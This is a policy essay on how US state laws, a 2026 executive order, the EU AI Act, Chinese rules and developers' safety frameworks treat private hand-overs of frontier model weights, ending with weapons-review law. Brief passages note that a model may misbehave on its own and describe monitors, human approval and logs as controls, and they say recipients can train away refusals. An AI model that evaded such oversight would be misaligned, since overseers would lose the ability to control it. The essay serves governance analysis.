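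New York's amended RAISE Act defines "deploy" almost word for word as California does, with the same exception for developing or evaluating the model. It likewise requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The amendment removed the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the requirement to record tests that others could repeat, and the treatment of a developer's own use as deployment. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also replaced the computing-based test for a large developer with one based on revenue. A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so a buyer that has never trained a model is outside the definition whatever its revenue.

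Transfer still appears in only one provision of the New York bill. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A sale of the model therefore triggers a duty to renew the statement, but not to test the model. The bill is also inconsistent about who is responsible for the statement. Only large frontier developers have to file, but the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, and the bill does not define a large frontier model. A buyer that isn't a large frontier developer might conclude that it has no duty to file but can still be fined if there is no current statement.

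Hochul's signing memo, as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. She evidently expected the original developer to keep reporting incidents, as best it could, after it handed over a model and others changed it. The word "unaffiliated" would be unnecessary if an affiliate could never be a third party, so it also weakly supports treating delivery to a subsidiary as a deployment. A phrase in a memo is limited evidence, but there seems to be little else.

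The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares it with California's SB 53 and marks the key differences. The two definitions are similar enough that a developer about to transfer a model can usually rely on one analysis for both states.

### Illinois and a draft federal law

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin in January 2028.

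The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit covers the company's conduct and does not test the model, but it could still matter for transfers. If a developer has promised to test every model before the weights leave its servers, and then skips the tests for a favoured customer, the auditor is supposed to discover the failure and describe it in a report. If the developer never made that promise, the auditor has no failure to report.

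The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds one word, "researching", to California's definition of "deploy". A hand-over is exempt if its primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. Universities will probably welcome the addition, but it could be read too broadly. The model itself must be the subject of the research, so the exemption covers a laboratory that studies how the model represents chemistry but not one that uses the model to do chemistry. Los Alamos used o3 mainly as a tool for other research, so a similar delivery would be a deployment in Illinois. A laboratory that did both kinds of research would have to say which was its primary purpose.

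Illinois has no rights-transfer clause either. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year and whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. As in New York, the act addresses changes of ownership through a filing requirement.

Congress may replace or add to these state laws. The draft Great American AI Act largely follows the states' definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it would set a revenue threshold for every "frontier developer", while the states set one only for large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue could then train a powerful model and sell it to a single buyer without either company meeting the definition. Under the three states' laws, the start-up would at least have to produce the short transparency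 report.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government already has its own scheme, which begins before a public launch. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

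The triggering event under the order is a limited hand-over to a few selected outsiders. A developer that planned to give a model to three banks and a power company would be expected to let the government see it first, even if the public launch was months away. The order does not distinguish between partners who use the model on the developer's servers and partners who receive the weights. The government may get less than 30 days for testing, since that is the maximum.

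The scheme also applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through a classified process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models, so a developer that releases a model without showing the government anything faces no legal penalty under the order.

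Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies at the White House briefing agreed to the arrangement. However, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covers, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. A small developer may therefore not know whether the government would want to see its model before a sale.

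*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from review. This is nearly the opposite of how transfers should be chosen for advance checks, since published weights are the ones a developer can't recall. There are economic reasons for the exemption, though, and the framework's thresholds might exclude most of these models anyway.

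The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The article's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is a fair worry about a voluntary scheme run by a government that is also a large customer. On December 3, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four main goals of a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. One goal was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor. The auditors could examine private transfers as well as launches, but whether they will depends on terms the public hasn't seen.

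### The European Union's three terms

The EU's AI Act uses the terms of product safety law, which focuses on when a product reaches the market. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to its user for first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose.

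Only AI systems can be put into service in this sense. The duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market. The Act also defines a "deployer" as the person or organisation that uses an AI system. If a developer gives a model to a bank, the developer has deployed it under California law, but under the Act the bank becomes the deployer when it uses a system that contains the model.

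The EU AI Act covers the sale of a model's weights to a single bank if the bank is in the EU. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, list direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to place a model on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a developer would be taking a risk by assuming that weights delivered on a drive are not a physical copy.

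Because placing on the market is the *first* supply, it happens once for each model. A developer that has offered a model through a website since March does not place it on the market again when it sells the weights in September. This resembles the gap in SB 53, but the EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues for as long as the model is on the market. Under the code of practice, developers should also revisit their assessment when circumstances change materially, and a first release of the weights would probably count as such a change.

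Besides the full assessment, the code requires the developer to have a safety framework and the necessary safeguards in place before the model reaches the market. The developer should normally deliver its report to the AI Office by the day of release, though the AI Office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one. The code's list of risk sources to consider includes how the developer plans to release and distribute the model and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. A developer that intends to sell a model's weights therefore can't rely only on tests run with its own filters in place.

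Handing an unfinished model to a co-development partner usually does not set off these duties, because sharing it is not the same as selling it. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The code's lighter tests during development still apply.

EU law is also unclear on whether a transfer between affiliates triggers the duty. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to its product rules, treats a product as made available when ownership, possession or some other right passes from one legal or natural person to another. Two companies in the same group are separate legal persons, so a delivery between them could qualify if it is part of a commercial activity. But a company that keeps a model for purely internal processes has generally not placed it on the market, unless those processes are essential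 to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that buys a finished model and has never trained one doesn't fit this definition comfortably. The Commission's guidelines cover one such case, in which a developer hands over a model outside the EU and the recipient builds it into a system that it sells in the EU. The original developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use of the model in the EU, in which case the recipient becomes the provider. A recipient that substantially retrains a model can also become the provider of the changed version. Under the guidelines, whether retraining is substantial depends mainly on how much computing it uses.

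This is the closest equivalent in current law to New York's dropped clause, but it shifts responsibility for a different reason. The New York clause would have made the recipient responsible because it owned the model, while the guidelines make the recipient responsible because it brought the model into a market that the developer had tried to avoid.

The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion does not mention general-purpose models, so it is arguable whether it covers a developer that supplies a defence ministry with a model alone rather than a complete system. If the developer also sells the model to businesses, it owes the usual duties because of those sales. If it built the model only for the ministry, it could argue strongly that it owes nothing under the Act, particularly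 because national security remains a matter for the member states.

The Act separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Having a university as a customer does not exempt a general-purpose model.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems and to simplify compliance. The proposal did not change the definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available", so it gave developers no new way to avoid treating a private delivery of weights as supply.

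### China's test of service to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, have a trigger much closer to the ordinary meaning of deployment. They apply to organisations that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

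A developer that sells weights to a Chinese bank for fraud detection would not set off these duties. If the bank later put the model behind a public chatbot, the bank would be the service provider and would have to comply, even if it had never trained a model. This is nearly the reverse of California, where the seller owes the report and the bank owes nothing. Chinese regulators have mostly been concerned with what a service tells the public, so it makes sense that they put the duties on whoever runs it. The rule is much less useful when a private recipient could use a model for hacking or weapons work without offering a public service.

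### The hand-overs that escape

The table shows whether each kind of hand-over sets off a duty. For the three American states, "yes" mostly means a duty to publish. The executive order column describes a voluntary scheme, and the China column covers only the Interim Measures.

| Hand-over | California, New York, Illinois | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's weights sold to one company | Yes | Only if the company is a "trusted partner" | Yes | No |
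| Weights sold after the developer has already launched the same model online | No new report | Unclear | No new placing on the market, but duties continue | No |
| Weights shared with a co-developer | No, while development is the main purpose | Unclear | Usually no | No |
| Weights sent to an affiliate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Launch by a buyer that has trained nothing | No report or framework from the buyer | Unclear | Usually the original developer's duty | Yes, if the buyer serves the public |
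| Delivery to a defence agency | Yes, but the risk assessment can leave out lawful federal activity | The government gets access first | No, if exclusively for defence | No |
| Open-weight release of a new model | Yes | Reportedly exempt | Yes | Not by itself |

A developer can't avoid the American state laws or the EU's just by choosing a private customer. But in California, it can lawfully sell a model's weights without reporting on what the model does when its filters are gone, if it first launches a hosted version with good filters and a published report. Companies tend to do things in this order anyway, as OpenAI did with o3.

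The gap in the state laws for buyers that have trained no models is smaller for now, because few companies sell all the rights to a frontier model. It would grow if such sales became more common, for instance through bankruptcies. After a bankruptcy sale, the buyer would have the weights and the customers, but only the seller would have duties under the state laws, and it might have no staff left to carry them out.

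## What developers' safety frameworks say about models run by others

California and New York leave most testing to developers' own safety frameworks, so when a developer sells a model's weights to a single customer, the tests it must run are mostly the ones it has promised. Google DeepMind's framework clearly covers such a sale, OpenAI's probably does, and Anthropic's main framework doesn't mention it. None of these frameworks lists the safeguards a recipient must keep or addresses what happens if the recipient alters the model.

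METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea for these frameworks in 2023, and twelve developers have since published one, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In a typical framework, the developer names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards and security when a model reaches one. Developers wrote most of these provisions with their own products in mind.

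### Which hand-overs count as deployment

The broadest definition is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". The company normally has to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment. If it delivered a new model to one bank before launching it anywhere else, it would have to assess the model before the delivery. The definition may also cover some affiliates. Internal deployment means release to Google employees only, so a delivery to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, seems to be external.

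After a model's first external deployment, Google DeepMind repeats the assessment only if a later version has meaningfully greater capabilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Selling the weights of a model already online does not change its capabilities, so it would not require a new assessment. But if the model has already reached a threshold, Google DeepMind's reviewers must find the remaining risk of each proposed external deployment acceptable. A sale of the weights would presumably need its own approval, because the safeguards would differ.

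OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not define deployment, but it gives examples of deployments that need testing. One is a significant change in how people can use an existing model that makes OpenAI's earlier reports on it "no longer reasonably applicable", such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". This example addresses the gap in California's law that lets a developer launch a hosted model and then sell its weights without a second report. "Releasing weights" might mean only publishing them, but the reasons for testing again also apply to delivering them privately. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

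That promise is in a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. It omits the example about weights and says only that OpenAI's safeguards take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy". A regulator who wanted new tests before a sale of weights would have to rely on this vaguer wording, perhaps together with California's own definition of "deploy".

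In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its voluntary framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing 2025 version when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under that version, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. The duty for the most dangerous models therefore begins before any transfer, and OpenAI could not avoid it by transferring the model to a private customer.

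Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't define deployment either. It commits Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all "publicly deployed" models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. A model that Anthropic delivers privately to one customer is not publicly deployed and isn't obviously internal, so the policy doesn't clearly require a report on it, though Anthropic would probably test it anyway. This gap could matter because in June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for US national security customers.

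Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including "deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy, so the officer should notice an unusual deal. The review is well timed if it happens before the weights leave Anthropic. But the policy has no rule about transferred weights, so much depends on the officer's judgment.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says it covers capability evaluations, weight protection and incident response, and calls the *Responsible Scaling Policy* its voluntary policy. A gap in the voluntary policy therefore doesn't remove any duty Anthropic has under SB 53.

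The table compares the three developers' main voluntary frameworks. "No provision" means that the framework doesn't address the point, even indirectly.

| Question | OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Anthropic, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it define deployment? | No definition, but it covers "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold not already dealt with | External deployments are "model releases to entities outside of Google" | No definition; Risk Reports cover "all publicly deployed models" and some internal ones |
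| Does it cover licensed or on-site weights? | Probably, since "releasing weights" can require new reports | Yes, but "small scale and private releases" may skip the capability assessment | No provision on weights; an officer reviews "major contracts" |
| Does it require separate tests of custom or government versions? | Only for significant changes, such as "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Only for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the earlier assessment | No provision on such versions; a public model needs a new analysis if "significantly more capable" |
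| Which safeguards must the recipient keep? | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| What happens if the recipient alters the model? | No provision afterwards; earlier tests should include "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | No provision | No provision |

### The exemption for small private releases

Google DeepMind's broad definition has an exemption that could exclude many transfers. The company may skip the capability assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. Its glossary defines these deployments as small, private releases "restricted to particular external groups or organizations".

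That definition depends on how many people get the model, not on what they can do with it. It covers both a sale of weights to one bank and hosted access for five testers, although Google could cut off only the testers, and could do so in a minute.

The size of a release matters for some risks. A public chatbot with millions of users will have a few who want to build a weapon, while a single bank is unlikely to employ such a person. But size is a poor predictor of whether the customer will retrain the model or whether a thief could take the customer's copy.

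The exemption has a condition that partly makes up for this. Google DeepMind's reviewers must find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a dangerous threshold. If they applied this condition honestly, they would find it hard to approve delivering the weights of an untested model, particularly since the framework warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. However, the reviewers work inside the company. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the section on governance thin and said that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

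OpenAI's framework has a similar gap in public disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for "major deployments", which may not include delivering a model to one customer. It could test a model thoroughly before a private transfer and publish nothing without breaking this promise, though SB 53 would require a transparency report if the model were new.

### Applying OpenAI's framework to Los Alamos

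OpenAI issued its current framework on April 15, 2025, about a month before the briefcases reached Los Alamos. It lists o3 as an example of a model that needs testing before external deployment. OpenAI tested o3 before offering it to ChatGPT users that April, and reported that the model fell below "High", the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment, in every category it tracked.

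The delivery to Los Alamos would have required new tests if it counted as a significant change that made the April reports out of date. There is a good case that it did, because anyone with a readable copy of o3's weights could fine-tune the model, which ChatGPT users could not do. OpenAI's framework accounts for this difference, since testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, including by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI is going to release its weights.

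However, the framework covers a changed deployment only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI has not already dealt with. The Safety Advisory Group could have decided that the April reports still applied because o3 was far enough below the thresholds or the laboratory was trustworthy enough. The public doesn't know whether the group considered the delivery.

Even a full set of new tests might have missed the most distinctive risk, nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has set thresholds for each. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, which have no such thresholds. OpenAI said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it plans to consult the US government about these risks instead.

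This reason seems sound, but it supports giving Los Alamos a share of the testing, because the laboratory has the classified information and cleared staff that OpenAI lacks. OpenAI's framework provides for consultation with the government but does not require the recipient to run the tests that OpenAI can't before a model is delivered.

### Custom and government versions

A government customer may want a version that refuses fewer requests, as the Pentagon did. OpenAI already aims to run its capability tests on a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, so its results should still give some indication of what the customer's version can do.

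If the safeguards report relies on refusals to keep the risk low, and the customer's version doesn't refuse, the report no longer describes the product. This looks like the kind of change for which OpenAI's framework requires new work. But according to a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold will not ordinarily need extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have grown significantly. A custom version of a weaker model could therefore go to a customer with little additional testing.

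Google DeepMind treats all versions from the same original training run as one model. After further training, it checks a version's size, general benchmark scores and similar evidence to decide whether the version has improved enough to need the full assessment. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work after every small update, but it is less suited to a custom version that is no more capable than the original yet much more willing to help with a cyberattack. If the original had reached a threshold, the separate review of safeguards might catch the problem. If it had not, Google DeepMind reasons that the model can't do enough damage for its willingness to matter.

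### Safeguards that stay behind

OpenAI lists three ways to argue that people will not misuse a dangerous model. A developer can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to talk it out of refusing, that OpenAI monitors use and stops misusers in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy.

Once the weights are on a customer's isolated machine, the customer can train away the refusals and OpenAI can't monitor anything, so OpenAI has little except trust-based measures to rely on. It seems to have expected such cases, because its examples of these measures include identity checks, special usage rules for particular customers, and access conditions that vary by customer and may include "releasing weights".

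Trust can be a good reason to accept a transfer. Los Alamos screens its staff and guards its buildings, and its scientists presumably know more about nuclear weapons than o3 does. But it is hard to check that the trust was justified. OpenAI suggests gathering evidence by widening access gradually while carefully monitoring for abuse, which it can't do on a machine it can't reach. It would have to judge the customer before delivery and rely on the customer not changing afterward.

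A model can also misbehave on its own, even when the customer is trustworthy. OpenAI's possible safeguards against this include AI monitors, human approval of the model's actions, tamper-proof logs, and limits on the model's access to the internet and other tools. After a transfer, the recipient would have to run nearly all of these, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to make the recipient do so.

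The difficulty is clearest for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a covert influence campaign. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that monitoring after deployment may address many of these risks better than evaluating models before deployment. This is reasonable for ChatGPT, since a campaign may only become visible across many conversations. But when a customer runs its own copy of a model, OpenAI can't monitor it for manipulation and may not have tested it for manipulation either. A developer that transfers weights should reassess every risk it had planned to manage by monitoring users.

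Anthropic once planned a more explicit procedure for choosing trusted partners, a system of tiered access that it described in October 2024 (recorded in the policy's history, Anthropic 2026). Anthropic would assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use was, and this vetting would compensate for any safeguards Anthropic relaxed. The plan was explicitly non-binding and mainly concerned access to Anthropic's own services. Making the same two assessments would be a sensible minimum before transferring a model, though vetting a customer does not replace testing the model.

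### Security on other people's machines

Frameworks also set security standards for weights, and one might expect these standards to apply even when the weights are kept in a customer's building. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND that ranks security by the strength of the attackers it can keep out. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The measures beyond level 2 are meant to protect against insiders and well-funded criminals, and might include background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it.

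Google DeepMind defines these measures as protection against theft or modification by unauthorized people. A customer that has bought a copy is authorized to have it, and perhaps to modify it. On a narrow reading, then, the standard covers the copy in Google's data centre but not the customer's.

A broader reading that includes the customer's copy seems better. Google DeepMind's test is whether it has applied adequate security "to the model weights", and the copy in the customer's building contains the same weights. A thief can take whichever copy is easier to reach, so strong security at Google achieves little if the customer keeps its copy on an ordinary office server. But under the framework, Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if that security matches what others apply to similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

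OpenAI requires security controls for any model at the High threshold, including strict limits on access, constant monitoring and independent audits. It wrote these controls for its own staff and systems. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to protecting "unreleased" weights, and it isn't clear whether weights still count as unreleased after one customer has received them. They should, because the public still can't download them and they could still be a target for theft.

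Anthropic used to address third-party machines directly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out a security standard and a deployment standard for its more dangerous models, together known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Each had a clause requiring Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard's criteria even on the machines of a partner whose safeguards might differ.

When a cloud company hosts Claude, Anthropic could go through the standard one criterion at a time, recording who can access the weights, who monitors for misuse, who fixes newly discovered weaknesses and who audits the result. Where the host's protections fell short, Anthropic would have to add its own or get the host to improve them. This makes the standard depend on the model and not on who owns the data center, which is the right approach for transfers too.

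The standard would have been much harder to meet on a customer's air-gapped machine. Anthropic could document the customer's guards and passwords, but it could not monitor use or quickly repair a weakness. It would have needed the customer to do both, and a way to confirm that the customer had. Without that cooperation and confirmation, Anthropic would, to be honest, have had to record that the delivery did not meet the standard.

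Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current text has no such clause. Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so it may well have kept its practice for partners' machines. But the argument it recommends for the whole industry is mostly about people who cause catastrophes by using a developer's products or stealing its weights, and a customer that lawfully receives the weights and then misuses them falls into neither group.

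### When the recipient changes the model

None of the three frameworks provides for tests after a recipient alters its copy of a model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to reassess only their own new versions. A developer usually wouldn't know that a customer had retrained a model unless the contract required the customer to report it.

OpenAI partly deals with this in advance by running fine-tuning tests when it intends to release weights. Before the open-weight gpt-oss models were published in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained them to be as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even these versions stayed below the High threshold. They were testing what the public might do with the weights, which is also the right thing to test before a private delivery.

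Such tests can miss changes that the developer did not think of. OpenAI says it treats any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. It therefore watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. If a reassessment revealed greater risk in a hosted model, OpenAI could add safeguards or switch the model off. But if the model had been transferred, OpenAI could only warn the customer, and the framework doesn't commit it to do that.

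### Joint review by Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried another approach, in which the developer and the partner that ships its models reviewed them together. They established this process in 2021 under a joint Deployment Safety Board, according to the AI safety policies Microsoft published in October 2023. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or before a later deployment downstream. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of adversarial testing. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

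This design has an advantage when a partner has its own rights to a model, because the partner's launch can require a review even if the developer has launched nothing. The developer contributes its knowledge of the model and the partner contributes what it knows about the product and its users, and neither can assume that the other has done the work.

The process failed at least once. In 2022, Microsoft ran a small test in India of its Bing search engine with an early version of GPT-4, without the board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. A partner that can already run a model can launch it without the board's knowledge. A review before Microsoft received the model would have been harder to skip, though it could not have covered the details of a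 product that Microsoft had not yet built.

The board's present status is uncertain, and neither of OpenAI's current frameworks mentions it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides, and the company's board of directors can reverse the decision. Microsoft has no formal role in any of these steps. The two companies may still review launches together under a private agreement, but OpenAI does not promise this in either framework.

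### Other developers and outside reviews

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. Meta's, published in February, made release the main point of decision. The company would not release a model it classed as high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing one it classed as critical. Amazon committed in the same month to evaluate new frontier models before deployment and to re-evaluate deployed ones before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Transferring an existing model to a customer is not such an update, so Amazon's commitment to re-evaluate had much the same gap as Google DeepMind's.

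Outside reviews of developers' safety policies have mostly not examined how they treat models run by others. METR compares the policies under headings such as capability thresholds, the security of weights, and the conditions for halting deployment or development, but has no heading for models that someone else runs. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight companies in six areas, which included safety frameworks but not transfer. A developer could do quite well in both comparisons without saying what it would test before giving a customer its weights.

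## Weapons review and the supply of models to armed forces

AI laws mostly do not cover military use, and the EU's excludes purely military systems, but an older rule already covers new military equipment. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. This weapons review takes place well before anyone uses the weapon, and the producing state and the buying state may each have to conduct one. The rule is an attractive precedent for developers who supply models to armed forces, though parts of it suit them poorly.

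### What Article 36 requires

The duty arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon that is new to it, or a new means or method of warfare. Adoption, when the armed forces take a weapon into service, is the closest to deployment. Acquisition is the buyer's side of a transfer, and study and development come before both. Under the treaty, therefore, neither transfer nor deployment is the only trigger. A state that reviews a weapon before buying it still has to consider it again before bringing it into service.

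These reviews need not all be equally thorough. Buchan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*) thinks that a light review is enough while a state is only exploring an idea, that review should become more intensive during development, and that it can be shorter at adoption if the weapon has already passed. The EU's code of practice spaces out its tests of AI models in much the same way.

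The reviewer asks whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". Some treaties ban particular weapons, such as poison gas. General rules also apply, such as the one against weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Buchan adds that the reviewer must consider any other international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

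Each state reviews its own weapons. Dienelt (2018) writes in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* that some of the governments negotiating the Protocol wanted an international committee to consider bans on particular weapons, and others wanted an independent institution to gather facts about them. Opponents objected that this would amount to disarmament, which was not the purpose of the negotiations, and neither body was created.

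Dienelt also points out that Article 36 is an obligation of conduct and does not specify what a state must do after an unfavourable finding. On its face, it requires a state to evaluate a weapon but not to withhold it. In practice, though, a state that concludes that a weapon is illegal in all circumstances can't lawfully use it.

### Producer, buyer and modifier

The treaty does not explain how to carry out a review. The usual reference is a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) recommends that a state producing a weapon, whether "for its own use or for export", review it at the design stage, again while building and testing prototypes, and in any case before entering into the production contract. A state producing a weapon for export should therefore finish its review long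 before the buyer receives anything.

A buying state must do its own review before it signs the purchase agreement. It should first get all the relevant data from the seller, but it can't rely solely on the seller's or another government's opinion that the weapon is legal. Buchan gives two reasons: sellers may make impressive claims that turn out to be untrue, and a buyer may use the weapon with other equipment or tactics that the seller never considered. The second reason is especially relevant to general-purpose AI models because they have so many uses.

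Some governments require their own review even when a weapon has been cleared or adopted elsewhere. Britain reviews equipment that another country's forces already use. The US Navy needs its own review of a weapon that Army lawyers have already cleared, according to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The compendium, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes nine national procedures, mostly from the governments' answers to a questionnaire. The Netherlands may accept a foreign government's assessment if that government will substantiate it or has a good record, but it never treats a manufacturer's legal assurance as sufficient.

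Weapons reviewers must reach their own legal conclusion, but they may get their evidence from others. A Dutch commission that can't run specialist tests itself can ask the armed forces or a scientific institute to run them, or have the manufacturer run them to the commission's requirements. The government remains responsible for the review in each case. An AI rule could work the same way, with the buyer deciding what it needs to know about a model and the developer running the tests.

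In weapons review, a weapon is "new" if it is new to the state acquiring it. Lawand would have a state review a weapon it is buying for the first time even if other armies have used it for years. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires no second report when a developer sells the weights of a model it has already launched. If AI laws used "new" as weapons reviewers do, every first delivery to a new recipient would require at least some new review.

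A state must also review a weapon again if it plans a modification that would alter the weapon's function. Lawand recommends a further review if new evidence emerges about how the weapon performs, even after the purchase, or if the state joins a treaty that might affect the weapon's legality. Requiring a new review when new evidence emerges, even if the system itself has not changed, would be useful for AI because researchers often discover abilities in a model months after its release.

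### Approval with conditions

Instead of banning a weapon or approving it for unrestricted use, reviewers can usually require changes to it or approve it with restrictions. The armed forces then write these restrictions into their operating procedures or rules of engagement (their orders on when to use force). Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the Dutch had approved very few weapons without conditions.

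Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. AI evaluation reports could have the same form. A developer might report that a model summarises intelligence reports accurately in English but often invents details when it translates from Persian, and a buyer could turn that finding into a rule for its staff.

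Such conditions depend on the recipient's discipline. An army can order its soldiers to follow them and punish those who don't, while an AI developer can only put them in a contract and can't check compliance once the weights are on an isolated military network.

### The limits of weapons review

Article 36 binds states, not companies, so the treaty does not require a manufacturer to review or test its product or to give the buyer its data. A government can refuse to buy without the data, which gives a company that depends on military contracts a strong commercial incentive to provide it, but not a legal obligation.

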